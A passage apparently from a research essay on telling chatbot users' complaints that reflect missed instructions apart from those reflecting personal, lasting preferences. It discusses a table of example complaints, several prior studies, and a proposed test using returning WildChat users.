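| "Make it vegan", for a dinner guest | No | Probably not |
| "You forgot to say how long to boil it" | Yes | Yes, like everyone else |
| "I said no comments", after a request that ruled them out (case A) | Yes | Unknown |
| "No comments, as usual", after a request that didn't mention them (case B, in a fourth session) | No | Probably |

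Cases A and B need opposite treatment. A filter that classed all style complaints as matters of taste would reject both, so the shared model would miss case A's lesson about following instructions.

None of these studies applies both tests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say the complaints they removed might be useful for personalisation, but don't check which of them reflect lasting preferences. Li and colleagues instruct their second component to assume no preference that isn't in the request or the answer, so a vegan would have to repeat that preference every time. Jin and colleagues summarise what each user seems to want over many conversations, but don't sort complaints by whether other people would share them.

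WildChat could support a rough version of the combined test, since it includes people who came back over several weeks. Researchers could first ask whether each complaint would apply to anyone making the same request, then check whether the user who complained expressed the same wish in later conversations. The chatbot remembered nothing between conversations, so a vegan who came back for another recipe would have had to mention being vegan again.
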